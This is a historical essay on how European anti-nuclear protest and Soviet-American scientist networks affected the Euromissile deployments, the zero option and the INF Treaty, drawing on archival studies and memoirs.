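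Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) grew from about 4,000 members in 1979 to perhaps 250,000 in 1983, including local groups. It was then about as big as the Labour Party, and 70% of its national members voted Labour. CND was counting on Labour, which also opposed the missiles, but the party lost heavily in June 1983 and Margaret Thatcher won a majority of 144. In *Britain's Nuclear Role*, Julian Lewis, a Conservative politician, blames Labour's policy of giving up British nuclear weapons for much of the damage to the party in 1983 and again in 1987. Victory in the Falklands War and a split in the Labour Party also helped Thatcher. Bromley and Rosenberg think the British movement's largest tangible success was the cancellation of a national civil defence exercise in 1982, after Labour councils across the country had declared themselves nuclear-free zones.

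Italy mattered because West Germany refused to be the only non-nuclear country to host the missiles, so that the Soviet Union could not single it out. Colbourn (2023), in *Arms Control and Deterrence*, a paper that draws on her 2022 book *Euromissiles*, points out that Belgium and the Netherlands kept putting off their decisions, which left only Italy to meet this condition. In her view the programme depended in large part on the Italian parliament. Two-thirds of the people of Comiso, the Sicilian town chosen for the base, signed a petition against it, according to the Wilson Center's *Whither Pax Atomica*. But the Italian left was divided. The Communists opposed the missiles from outside the government, while the Socialists led the coalition that accepted them.

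An Italian refusal might have done less harm than Colbourn suggests. On his first visit to Washington as chancellor, in November 1982, Kohl privately told Reagan that West Germany would take its missiles even if every other European country pulled out. Geiger found that this surprised even experienced members of Kohl's staff. Kohl's promise, made a year before the largest marches, meant that protesters in Rome or The Hague no longer had a chance of stopping the missiles in West Germany by persuading their own governments to refuse.

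### Delay in Belgium and the Netherlands

According to the Wilson Center's *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis*, the Netherlands had been the weak link in NATO's attempt to modernise its nuclear forces in 1977 and 1978, during an international scandal over the neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly by radiation. In 1979 the Dutch government went along with NATO's plan but postponed a decision on the 48 missiles meant for its own territory. Belgium, also due to receive 48, did much the same.

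Churches provided much of the Dutch movement's organisation, but played a smaller part in Britain. Their involvement gave the Dutch movement influence over the Christian Democrats, who led the government, relied on churchgoing voters and had members of parliament who opposed the missiles. A Dutch prime minister who pressed ahead with the missiles could lose his majority. Thatcher did not face that risk, because few of her voters or colleagues sympathised with CND.

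In June 1984 the prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, delayed the decision by announcing that the Netherlands would take the missiles only if the Soviet Union had more SS-20s on 1 November 1985 than it had that June. The Soviet Union kept adding them. Dutch campaigners collected about 3.7 million signatures against deployment, in a country of fewer than 15 million people, but Lubbers kept to his condition and signed an agreement with the United States in November 1985. The missiles were due in 1988, but none arrived because the INF Treaty came first.

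This is the best evidence from the five countries that protest delayed a weapons programme, but the success was limited. The Dutch and Belgian missiles together made up about a sixth of the 572 that NATO planned, Belgium took its first ones only sixteen months late, and the Dutch government had agreed to take its share before the treaty spared it from having to. The five countries are also not really separate cases, since each government watched the others, and Kohl's promise made the smaller countries' hesitation less dangerous to NATO.

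### Pressure for talks

The allied governments had more success in pushing Washington to negotiate. Carter's officials had held exploratory talks on the Euromissiles in October 1980. When Reagan took office the following January, his administration began a long review of arms-control policy and was in no hurry to resume the talks. Richard Allen, his first national security adviser, and Allen's aides objected to "blackmail" by the Europeans. Wittner also quotes Weinberger complaining of their "moaning and groaning".

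By then British diplomats had concluded that West Germany, above all, could not go through with deployment unless talks resumed. Barton's *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies*, a study based largely on British government files, describes how they made the case in Washington. In February 1981 Thatcher and her foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, explained Europe's political realities to Weinberger. On 30 April Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, told the National Security Council that Thatcher and Carrington had both said European leaders could not keep public support for the missiles without a date for talks. Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's deputy, did not want to be rushed by allies. Reagan would not name a day, but he let Haig announce that negotiations would begin before the end of the year.

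In May Schmidt put pressure on his party by threatening to resign if it turned against the missiles. He also visited Washington, after which Reagan publicly committed to giving negotiation and deployment equal weight. The talks opened in Geneva on 30 November.

The evidence for European influence includes minutes of the April meeting as well as officials' recollections from years later. The influence was indirect, though. Although Carrington told Haig in July that Britain's worried public included "very many middle of the road people", he and Thatcher wanted talks chiefly to get the missiles accepted. NATO had already promised talks in 1979. Protest probably brought them forward, when the Pentagon would gladly have waited, by frightening governments that disagreed with the protesters.

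### Where the zero option came from

Peace campaigners were calling for the removal of both sides' missiles well before Reagan did. In April 1980, in London and several other capitals, a group that included the historian E. P. Thompson and the activist Mary Kaldor launched an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament. One of its early pamphlets was titled *No Cruise Missiles, No SS20s*. The campaigners' wider aims included a nuclear-free zone "from Poland to Portugal".

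The idea had also come up inside NATO in 1979, when the Dutch wanted to announce that a good enough agreement could cancel all the new missiles. The British and Americans refused because they thought the announcement would weaken the case for having the missiles. NATO's confidential planning paper set a goal of equal limits at the "lowest possible level" and called complete elimination "highly unlikely".

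The allies disagreed partly because they wanted the missiles for different reasons. Schmidt worried that the Soviet Union had modern SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe while NATO had nothing similar on land. If the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles, NATO would need none, so he could accept a deal that left neither side with such missiles. Michael Quinlan, the British defence ministry's leading thinker on deterrence, worried about a gap in NATO's own forces. It had short-range nuclear weapons for the battlefield and long-range ones for all-out war, but only ageing bombers in between. If a Soviet attack left NATO to choose between a battlefield weapon and all-out war, its threat of either might not be believable. Quinlan could not accept the same deal because the gap would remain even if every SS-20 disappeared.

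In July 1981 a senior West German arms control official privately told the British that he shared their doubts about the zero option. Barton writes that within about a month, domestic pressure had persuaded Schmidt's government that NATO could not leave it out of its public position. Schmidt and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, lobbied for it in Washington, in other NATO capitals and with the Soviet leadership. Geiger describes this as an attempt to undercut the protesters. The West Germans preferred "zero plus", in which eliminating the missiles would be the final goal but NATO would also accept equal numbers above zero.

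Many West German protesters rejected the zero option because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it and the talks to stall. Kohl's party at first attacked it for the opposite reason, calling it a fantasy that would let NATO avoid modernising its weapons, but changed its mind once Reagan endorsed it.

### The argument in Washington

The Pentagon took up the zero option in the autumn of 1981, to the surprise of British diplomats. Its advocate was Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who distrusted arms control. Perle wanted the offer to drop the "plus" and to cover Soviet missiles in Asia as well as Europe.

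Haig thought the proposal was "not negotiable" and would look like a frivolous propaganda exercise. Weinberger at first "was afraid that the Soviets would accept it", Perle recalled, and that the United States would then have to cancel its missiles. By 13 October Weinberger supported it. He told the National Security Council that if the Soviet Union refused, it would take the blame and the Europeans would have no alternative to deployment. If it agreed, he said, the United States would regain the balance it had lost.

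The State Department had assured the British that Reagan would never choose the strict version. They learned that he had chosen it on the day he announced it, 18 November. Thatcher welcomed the offer within hours as "a most important initiative", although she and her officials hoped it would never take effect. She needed American help to keep Britain's own nuclear weapons out of the talks, and Barton thinks she believed she had to show public loyalty in return.

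The suspicion that the offer was designed to fail is hard to dismiss. Thomas Graham of the arms-control agency told Wittner that it was "a formula for stalemate". Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, said he knew at first hand that some of its designers expected the Soviet Union to reject it. Reagan's written directive gave the negotiators no fallback position.

It fits some of the people involved better than others. Perle was lukewarm about the missiles, which he thought too few to be worth the political trouble, so Soviet acceptance would not have upset him much. Weinberger's argument in October allowed for the Soviets either accepting or refusing. Reagan seems to have liked the proposal because it was simple and might lead to abolition. In his memoirs he gave another reason, that the zero option "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands were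 in the streets. Edwin Meese and Robert McFarlane also remembered it as an answer to the protests. Reagan's speech was timed to reach European audiences.

That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official, had a drink with Kaldor. "We got the idea of the 'zero option' from your banners," he told her, according to Wittner. He was probably teasing her, though people often cite the remark as a confession. Burt had argued for zero plus and lost, so he was not the best witness to Perle's intentions. The joke worked because the official American position now matched a slogan campaigners had been carrying for a year or more.

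### Away from zero and back again

By the middle of 1982 the talks in Geneva had stalled, and many Europeans had come to see the zero option as proof that the Americans were not serious. In July the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, acting on his own authority, suggested to his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, that each side keep 75 launchers in Europe. Under this proposal, which became known as the "walk in the woods", the United States would give up the Pershing II, the faster of its two missiles, but would have 300 warheads to the Soviet Union's 225. Neither government took up the idea.

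*The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), a history by four former American officials, concludes that protest in Europe "had little effect on the course of the negotiation". The same passage says that the protesters' efforts helped motivate Nitze. Both statements can be true, since Nitze's plan failed, but the next American move is harder to reconcile with the history's conclusion.

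British officials had been working quietly with Burt since September 1982 on an alternative to zero. They feared that public support for deployment was weakening, and that West German politicians would demand a year's postponement. Barton finds that calls in Congress for a freeze were also weakening Perle's side. In February 1983 Francis Pym, the British foreign secretary, told Vice-President Bush that the moment to move might be very close. In Burt's account, Pym was "brutal" about zero having outlived its usefulness. On 23 March, the day of his SDI speech, Reagan told Thatcher that he would negotiate an interim agreement. Each side could keep an equal number of warheads, up to 450, with zero as the eventual aim. Perle angrily accused the British of mobilising European opinion against him.

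Public pressure had helped produce the zero option in November 1981, and sixteen months later it helped push the Americans to stop insisting on it. Allied governments wanted a position their voters would find reasonable, and by early 1983 the zero option, which had seemed generous when it was proposed, seemed inflexible. The interim offer also failed, and the Soviet negotiators left in November 1983 when the Pershing IIs arrived.

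When the talks resumed in March 1985, the Americans again offered either zero or equal limits. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev accepted zero for Europe, with a small force for each side elsewhere. In the spring of 1987, the Soviets also offered to scrap shorter-range missiles, with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km. This "double zero" alarmed Western European conservatives, who thought it would weaken the American commitment to defend Western Europe. Bohlen and colleagues explain that the alternative was to accept new American missiles to match the Soviet ones, and that European governments did not want another domestic fight like the last. In July, Gorbachev agreed to give up the intermediate-range missiles in Asia as well.

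West Germany still had 72 old Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the warheads. In June 1987 Kohl insisted that the missiles had never been part of the talks. On 26 August he agreed to dismantle them once the superpowers had carried out their treaty. His allies were losing patience, and he did not want to jeopardize a planned visit by Erich Honecker, the East German leader. But Gassert argues that public opinion mattered most. In September 1983, 53% of West Germans told pollsters they felt threatened from the East, while four years later 63% said they did not. Kohl's party had lost votes in two state elections that spring, and the Free Democrats could have joined the opposition to form a majority for giving up the missiles. Activists were also planning to blockade the missile depots.

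Gassert concludes that the peace movement lost the battle over the Euromissiles in 1983 but "won the 'peace'" in 1987. This is plausible but hard to prove. The movement shrank in these years, and its 1987 Easter marches were far smaller than those of four or five years earlier. As Gassert acknowledges, the historian Jeffrey Herf attributes the change in public opinion to Gorbachev, whereas Wittner sees a delayed victory for the movement. The timing supports Herf's view, because fear of the Soviet Union fell after Gorbachev took over. Years of argument about nuclear weapons may have made West Germans more willing to believe Gorbachev, but the polls can't separate the two influences.

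### Who wrote the terms?

Bromley and Rosenberg write that the treaty would meet the movement's central demand after the movement had been defeated politically in every country concerned. They add that the initiative came from the Soviet Union, although the protesters had aimed mainly at NATO governments. Some admirers of the movement conclude, less carefully, that it lost the fight over deployment but set the treaty's terms.

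The protesters' strongest claim to credit is for the goal of zero missiles. Officials nearly always proposed something higher when left to themselves. NATO's planners in 1979 wanted equal limits, Nitze suggested 75 launchers, the American offer of 1983 allowed up to 450 warheads, and as late as 1986 the two sides were discussing 100 warheads each in Europe. Schmidt would have had much less reason to lobby for elimination without the demonstrations, and Perle would have gained less from an offer with such wide public appeal. An agreement might still have followed once Gorbachev was in power, but it could easily have left some missiles on both sides.

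The campaigners had little influence on the rest of the treaty. American officials insisted that it apply worldwide, allow inspectors to visit bases, and exclude British and French weapons. It did not cover missiles launched from aircraft and ships, in which, Colbourn notes, the United States had a clear advantage. It also did not establish the nuclear-free Europe that the campaigners wanted.

Sceptics reply that the Reagan administration chose the zero option as propaganda and that the offer meant nothing until a new Soviet leader accepted it. The offer did lie unused for five years, and Colbourn credits the final agreement much more to Gorbachev than to the new missiles, which others believe forced him to concede. The propaganda motive is a weaker objection, because the administration needed propaganda in Europe only while so many Europeans opposed its missiles. Perle's opponents in 1981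 also did not foresee that the offer would make the treaty very awkward for Thatcher and Kohl to refuse. Both leaders had praised the offer in public when they thought the Soviet Union would turn it down. They had misgivings about the treaty and, according to Bromley and Rosenberg, accepted it only under strong American pressure.

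## What Soviet sources say about scientists and protesters

On paper, the Soviet Union gave up much more than the United States in the INF Treaty, destroying 1,846 missiles to the Americans' 846 by the National Security Archive's count. Soviet leaders had to stop insisting on equal reductions, admit foreign inspectors and set aside their objections to SDI. Some of the people who advised these concessions had been talking to Western scientists for years. Soviet memoirs, party resolutions and notes from the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, therefore provide the best evidence that expert advocacy contributed to nuclear restraint. These sources also mention protesters, but usually as an audience that Soviet leaders were addressing.

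### How the scientists met

Pugwash, the oldest of these networks, began in 1957 as a conference of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. By the 1980s its working groups dealt with nuclear testing, missile defence, conventional forces and nuclear doctrine, according to The Nation. Through Pugwash and a related Soviet-American study group, Richard Garwin and Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, discussed cutting each side's arsenal to 2,000 warheads and then 1,000. The Soviet Union had about 30,000 at the time and the United States 20,000. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), a tribute to Velikhov that Garwin co-wrote, describes these discussions.

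The two countries' academies of sciences had a more official channel. The American academy set up a committee on arms control whose members, including Garwin, had advised their own government on nuclear weapons. Velikhov, who became chair of the committee's Soviet counterpart in 1982, had also worked on weapons policy from the inside. He had worked on powerful lasers, and around 1980 he took part in a Central Committee review that rejected a Soviet plan to put missile interceptors in orbit because it was too costly and too easy to attack. He therefore already had his own technical reasons to doubt SDI when Reagan announced it in 1983, and Western critics probably did more to confirm his opinion than to form it.

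Reagan's speech in March 1983 led Velikhov to found the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. The committee wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they still opposed missile defence. Jeremy Stone and Frank von Hippel replied for the Federation of American Scientists, a disarmament group founded by veterans of the wartime bomb project. Both men wanted to strengthen the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited such defences. That November the federation's leaders flew to Moscow and Tbilisi for talks. In December Velikhov and three colleagues spoke at a forum in the US Senate on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the planet.

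The Soviet committee's independence is hard to judge. Its American partners describe it as Velikhov's creation, but the historian Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that the Soviet leadership set it up to expand "controlled contacts" with freeze supporters. Both accounts could be accurate, since Velikhov could hardly have founded such a body without permission.

The physicians' group IPPNW, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, had an unusually well-placed Soviet founder, Yevgeny Chazov, a cardiologist who treated the country's leaders. The Nation's essay, which is sympathetic to all these groups, mainly describes an effect on Western audiences. People at home paid more attention to Bernard Lown, the American founder, when he had a Russian doctor beside him and had just met a Soviet leader, even if he said the same thing in Moscow as in Boston. The evidence about particular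 Soviet decisions is much better for the physicists.

Velikhov was influential because he had access to Gorbachev. He travelled to London with Gorbachev in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev became leader, and advised him closely afterwards. After the Geneva summit of November 1985, Gorbachev brought three academics into his inner group of advisers: Velikhov, Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, and Georgy Arbatov, a specialist on the United States. Arbatov had served on a commission of politicians led by the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. Its 1982 report argued for "common security", the idea that a country planning its own defence should consider how safe its adversary feels. Arbatov later wrote that the commission "began a very important stage in my life".

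### Epistemic communities in a closed state

Emanuel Adler's 1992 article *The emergence of cooperation* describes how such networks influence governments. Members of an epistemic community agree about causes (which weapons tempt a government to strike first, for example), about how to test such claims, and about the policies that follow. Adler wrote about an earlier generation of American strategists and scientists, who worked out the theory of arms control around 1960, brought it into the Kennedy administration and passed it on to Soviet counterparts. Both governments eventually acted on it in the ABM Treaty. Adler thought specialists had unusual influence on nuclear policy because no two nuclear-armed sides had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to base their expectations on somebody's model.

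Adler's article explains how ideas can spread, but not why the Soviet government adopted so many more of them in 1986 than in 1983. In *Unarmed Forces*, a 1999 book based on Russian archives and interviews, Matthew Evangelista looks for the answer in the structure of the Soviet state. He concludes that foreign scientists and activists at times played a crucial role because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society. Few people in such a state can reach the leader, but someone who persuades him doesn't also have to persuade a parliament, a hostile press or a rival ministry.

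*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) had already set out an odd consequence of this argument. After 1989 the Soviet political system opened up and disarmament campaigners could promote their policies more freely, but they became less effective at getting them carried out because their opponents had also gained access to more people. On this view, a network of experts is most effective in a closed state with a receptive leader. Evangelista's theory is therefore hard to separate from the simpler claim that Gorbachev was the cause, since no scientist put him in power.

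### The moratorium and the seismic stations

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests. He had promised a halt only until the end of the year, but he kept extending it, and the Soviet Union did not test again until 26 February 1987. The United States never joined. Evangelista credits the international disarmament movement with the original idea and, even more, with the extensions. The second claim is more convincing. Gorbachev had a Soviet precedent for the idea, because Nikita Khrushchev had stopped testing on his own in 1958 and the Americans had joined him within months. Continuing the halt for nearly nineteen months while the Americans tested was harder to justify to Soviet generals, and contacts with Western scientists gave Gorbachev a reason to go on.

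Americans who objected to a ban usually argued that nobody could verify it. The 1963 test ban had left out underground explosions because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Some opponents of a wider ban claimed that the Soviet Union could make a test look 300 times smaller to seismologists by setting off the bomb in a huge, deep cavern. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, three of the scientists involved, call this claim exaggerated in their memoir, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (2026). In a study of the test-ban negotiations, van der Vink and Paine accuse opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treating them as a fatal flaw. Christopher Paine had worked in Congress on legislation to stop the tests, so he was hardly neutral.

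In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that foreigners could put seismometers around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. He proposed a private laboratory to detect explosions and said, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was working on a similar plan. He presented it in May 1986 at a workshop in Moscow, where Velikhov had just arrived from the burning reactor at Chernobyl.

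Velikhov needed permission to sign the agreement of 28 May 1986, and spent a weekend seeking it. The agreement provided for three stations around the main test site in each country. Its purpose, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), was to show that verification "is not an obstacle to a nuclear test moratorium or ban". When the Politburo discussed the plan, there was strong opposition to opening the Soviet site before the Americans opened theirs.

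The party's formal approval, the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), is dated 9 July, the day the American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment. The committee accepted a memo from six senior figures, including the foreign and defence ministers and the minister in charge of making nuclear weapons. It put Velikhov at the head of the Soviet team and told the party's propaganda department to publish an interview with him in Pravda and arrange a television report from one of the stations. That month Velikhov described the work to foreign reporters as part of a private joint effort, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, although only the American side was private.

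The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that the Americans had placed about a dozen instruments in the hills by 14 July. They began by measuring background noise on a granite outcrop roughly 200 km from the test site. The permanent seismometers went into boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise.

The team chose instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, because these help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. In a Norwegian recording from September 1979, the signal between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz (vibrations per second) came from a distant earthquake. A Soviet test of only half a kiloton, about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, stood out as a narrow spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions in Kazakhstan to find out how sensitive their stations were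 and how well the rock carried high-frequency waves.

### What the stations proved

The project showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners run scientific instruments near its most important test site. For Americans who remembered decades of argument over inspections, this mattered at least as much as the measurements. The project also showed that stations inside the country could work and gave seismologists data for judging the size of Soviet tests.

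American officials had accused the Soviet Union of breaking a 150-kiloton limit on tests that both countries had agreed to observe. Rock that carries seismic waves well can make an explosion look bigger than it was. Amramina and Pilipenko, Russian historians of the project, write in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project") that the project showed the accusations were mistaken and restarted stalled talks.

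But the stations recorded no Soviet nuclear explosions in 1986 because the Soviet Union conducted none, and three stations around one test site could not settle every question about the rest of a very large country. On 1 August 1986, a seismic event occurred near the other Soviet test site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Data from the region could not show whether the Soviet Union had broken its own moratorium. Seismologists later used data from distant stations to identify the event as an earthquake, according to Smith, in *Geosciences*, but not quickly enough to prevent suspicion.

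The effect in Washington was immediate but incomplete. On 8 August Representative Edward Markey, the sponsor of the House freeze resolution, showed the first seismogram from Kazakhstan on the House floor. The House then voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union kept to its own halt. Supporters needed another six years to win over the Senate, and in October 1992 President Bush signed a law to stop testing. The Soviet scientists had expected to reach Nevada by November 1986 but had to wait until 1988.

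The contrast fits Evangelista's theory fairly well. Velikhov had American instruments in the ground within about six weeks of signing, despite objections from members of the Politburo. The Americans had the support of an elected House but still could not stop their own government from testing. The moratorium was supposed to bring about a joint halt to testing, and it did not do so while Gorbachev kept it going. It did delay the Soviet weapons programme, and von Hippel and his co-authors argue that it revived the campaign for the 1996 treaty banning all tests, which has still not entered into force.

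### Separating the missiles from SDI

At Reykjavik in October 1986 Gorbachev offered to remove the missiles from Europe only as part of a package. The United States would also have to agree to deep cuts in long-range weapons and keep its SDI research in the laboratory. Reagan complained afterwards in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian) that the package "has as its focus killing the US Strategic Defense Initiative". An INF Treaty was impossible as long as the Soviet Union insisted on the package.

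Soviet scientists had been arguing since 1983 that SDI was less of a threat than it seemed. Sagdeev led studies that advised against building a Soviet version and recommended cheaper ways of defeating an American one. Weapons designers came up with about 200 options and narrowed them to thirty, at an estimated tenth of the cost of the American programme. But the advice was not always this clear. Zubok cites indirect evidence from two of Gorbachev's colleagues that Velikhov's official commission on SDI "waffled". Some designers asked for money to respond to SDI even though they thought it was a bluff.

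Gorbachev had evidently absorbed at least part of the scientists' argument by March 1986, when he told the Politburo, "Maybe we should just stop being afraid of the SDI!" But he hadn't yet acted on it seven months later, when he let the Reykjavik summit fail over SDI.

The change came in February 1987, and at least three groups of advisers could claim credit for it. Members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, visited Moscow first, from 2 to 6 February. They included the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance. They told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, that the talks would not progress unless the two sides negotiated each issue separately. Akhromeyev defended negotiating them as a package.

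Later that month Velikhov brought scientists, doctors, clergy and retired generals to Moscow for a forum on a world without nuclear weapons. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and then become the country's best-known dissident, had just returned from internal exile. He called SDI a "Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940, and urged the Soviet leaders to stop making arms cuts depend on it. Von Hippel, Stone, Velikhov and Sagdeev had already made the same case. Von Hippel and colleagues write that Sakharov helped persuade the Politburo because he spoke in public and nobody had an effective reply.

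Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, made the argument that appears in the official papers. In a memorandum of 25 February, he analysed what Kissinger's group had said and recommended "untying the package". He said little about whether SDI would work. He argued that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had badly weakened Reagan, that the right controlled the administration, and that only a bold Soviet offer could produce a treaty in the two years Reagan had left. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests, which would damage its new image in Europe, and argued that an offer on the missiles would limit the damage.

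The tests resumed the next day, and the Politburo met. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he admitted that "it would be a step backwards", according to the notes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). Gorbachev had probably settled the matter with his senior colleagues beforehand. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, said they needed to regain the European public's trust after the test. Everyone present supported the change, and Gorbachev announced it on 28 February.

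Wittner, in the Boston Review, attributes the decision to the advice of antinuclear activists. He quotes Gorbachev telling the Politburo that it would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". The historian Frances FitzGerald gives much of the credit to Sakharov. But Savranskaya and Blanton say the internal documents point to other people. Their study, *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, is based on Soviet papers and interviews. They think Velikhov and Sagdeev helped reduce the fear of SDI, and that the trust Gorbachev and Reagan had built up at two summits may have mattered even more.

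Their version fits the documents better. The scientists made the concession seem safe, which was probably necessary, but Yakovlev based his case for making it that week on American politics and European opinion. Kissinger's group also makes it harder to judge how much credit experts deserve. Its members were former officials using their access, so their visit counts as expert advocacy, and Yakovlev's memorandum shows that it worked. But Kissinger opposed abolishing nuclear weapons when he came to Moscow.

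Yakovlev and Shevardnadze worried about how Europeans would react to even one Soviet underground test, even though the Americans were testing regularly. Gorbachev's moratorium had led Europeans to expect restraint, and years of marches had helped make nuclear weapons an issue on which European voters judged governments. Neither man quoted a protester's argument, but both wanted the approval of people the protesters had tried to influence.

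### Where the new thinking came from

Gorbachev used "new thinking" to mean a change in how the Soviet Union understood its security. Politburo members had privately agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war, but they still thought they had to match American forces. Gorbachev came to believe that a constant struggle for parity would not make the country safe and would prevent him from reforming it. By 1987 he was also saying that humanity's shared interests came before the struggle between communism and capitalism.

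Zubok names Western scientists as one of two outside groups that helped Gorbachev towards radical disarmament. The other was foreign leaders, including Thatcher, President François Mitterrand of France, Shultz and Reagan. In the spring of 1987 Thatcher, a firm believer in nuclear weapons, told Gorbachev that Soviet forces frightened Europeans who remembered the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia. He repeated her explanation several times in the Politburo. A foreigner's argument can rarely be traced so directly to a Soviet policy discussion.

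Some of the ideas came from the Soviet military. Official doctrine required troops to advance 150 km a day across Europe, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that they could not manage even 50 km on a nuclear battlefield and most would die of radiation sickness. Under Party doctrine, the planners could not publicly admit that victory was impossible. Akhromeyev's staff also drafted the 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. The drafters apparently expected the Americans to refuse, much as some of those who devised the zero option had expected the Soviets to. They also knew that abolition would leave the Soviet Union with its large conventional army. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than they did, and his spokesman Andrei Grachev thought Gorbachev used it to trap the military into supporting deep cuts.

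Shevardnadze later said that the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 "tore the blindfold from our eyes". The accident forced officials to deal with radioactive fallout over large areas and led them to permit public debate about nuclear dangers. Gorbachev also had strong feelings of his own about nuclear weapons. He recalled refusing to order a response during an exercise simulating an American attack, saying "I will not press the button even for training purposes."

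Gorbachev could act on his convictions because so few people could stop him. In April 1987 Shultz asked for the treaty to include the Oka, a new Soviet missile that the army had tested only to about 400 km, below the treaty's 500 km limit. Akhromeyev opposed this. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze left him out of the part of the meeting in which they accepted Shultz's request, then invited him in to discuss other weapons, so that newspaper reports made it look as if he had agreed. The army had to destroy 239 of the missiles. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the defence minister and other senior officers who had opposed him. The closed state that Evangelista describes favoured Velikhov because it allowed Gorbachev to overrule the military's own experts.

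### What Gorbachev and his aides said about protest

In public, Gorbachev was generous to Western campaigners. In 1985 he appealed to the Union of Concerned Scientists with proposals to stop the arms race. At the Moscow forum in February 1987, he asked the "giant social movement" against nuclear weapons to support both disarmament and his reforms at home. Shevardnadze told Zubok in 1999 that leading scholars and scientists had warned in the 1980s of a nuclear disaster, and that Soviet leaders had understood from these warnings that disarmament was essential.

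There are good reasons to discount some of this. Gorbachev wanted help from the people he was praising, because Western public opinion was one of his few ways to put pressure on Reagan. Zubok thinks Gorbachev's contacts with the freeze movement probably had a manipulative side, although Gorbachev and his advisers also seem to have been sincerely looking for allies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its former leaders had another reason, pride, to credit world opinion rather than American pressure. Their Western interviewers often hoped to hear that the movement had mattered.

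The scientists' own accounts have a similar weakness. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran describe events they took part in, and two of their main sources are Velikhov's memoir and their own memories. Their dates and details mostly agree with the official papers, which helps confirm what happened but is less useful for judging how much their work influenced Gorbachev.

Gorbachev's private remarks are more informative. After Reykjavik he stressed to the Politburo that his press conference had strongly affected world opinion, and the peace movements in particular. Gromyko and the head of the KGB praised a great propaganda victory. In the same discussion Gorbachev assured the military that "one must not let pacifist sentiments penetrate the armed forces". He and his colleagues clearly valued Western protesters as a source of pressure on NATO governments, but these remarks do not show that the protesters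 changed the Soviet leaders' minds about anything.

Evangelista argues that specialists with access to Soviet policymakers, such as von Hippel, influenced Soviet thinking. Randall Forsberg, the founder of the freeze, was another of these specialists, and she got a better hearing in Moscow as a defence analyst than as a protest leader. With researchers from Denmark, West Germany and Britain, she promoted "non-offensive defence", the idea that an army should be able to repel an invasion but not launch one. European advocates presented the idea at the Moscow forum, and in December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. The Nation reports that Soviet officials credited the Danish researcher Anders Boserup and others with a central role in the later talks on conventional forces.

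### Would Gorbachev have disarmed anyway?

Pugwash had been meeting for almost thirty years when Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and its record under earlier leaders does not suggest that expert contacts could produce large cuts on their own. Vitaly Kataev, a former Central Committee official, said that a few party secretaries and the defence minister decided to deploy the SS-20 without expert advice and under heavy pressure from missile designers and factories. Velikhov's committee and the American federation exchanged visits and papers in 1983 and 1984, but Soviet policy barely changed. The experts and their ideas were already available, but there was no leader willing to act on them until Gorbachev.

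It remains unclear whether Gorbachev needed the scientists. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have produced dozens of elaborate studies of how ideas influenced Soviet policy but only a few thin accounts of the country's economic incentives. Gorbachev's own words give some support to an economic explanation. Before the Reykjavik summit, he warned his colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race "because we are at the limit of our capabilities". His aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that the country could not revive until it was free of the burden of the arms race.

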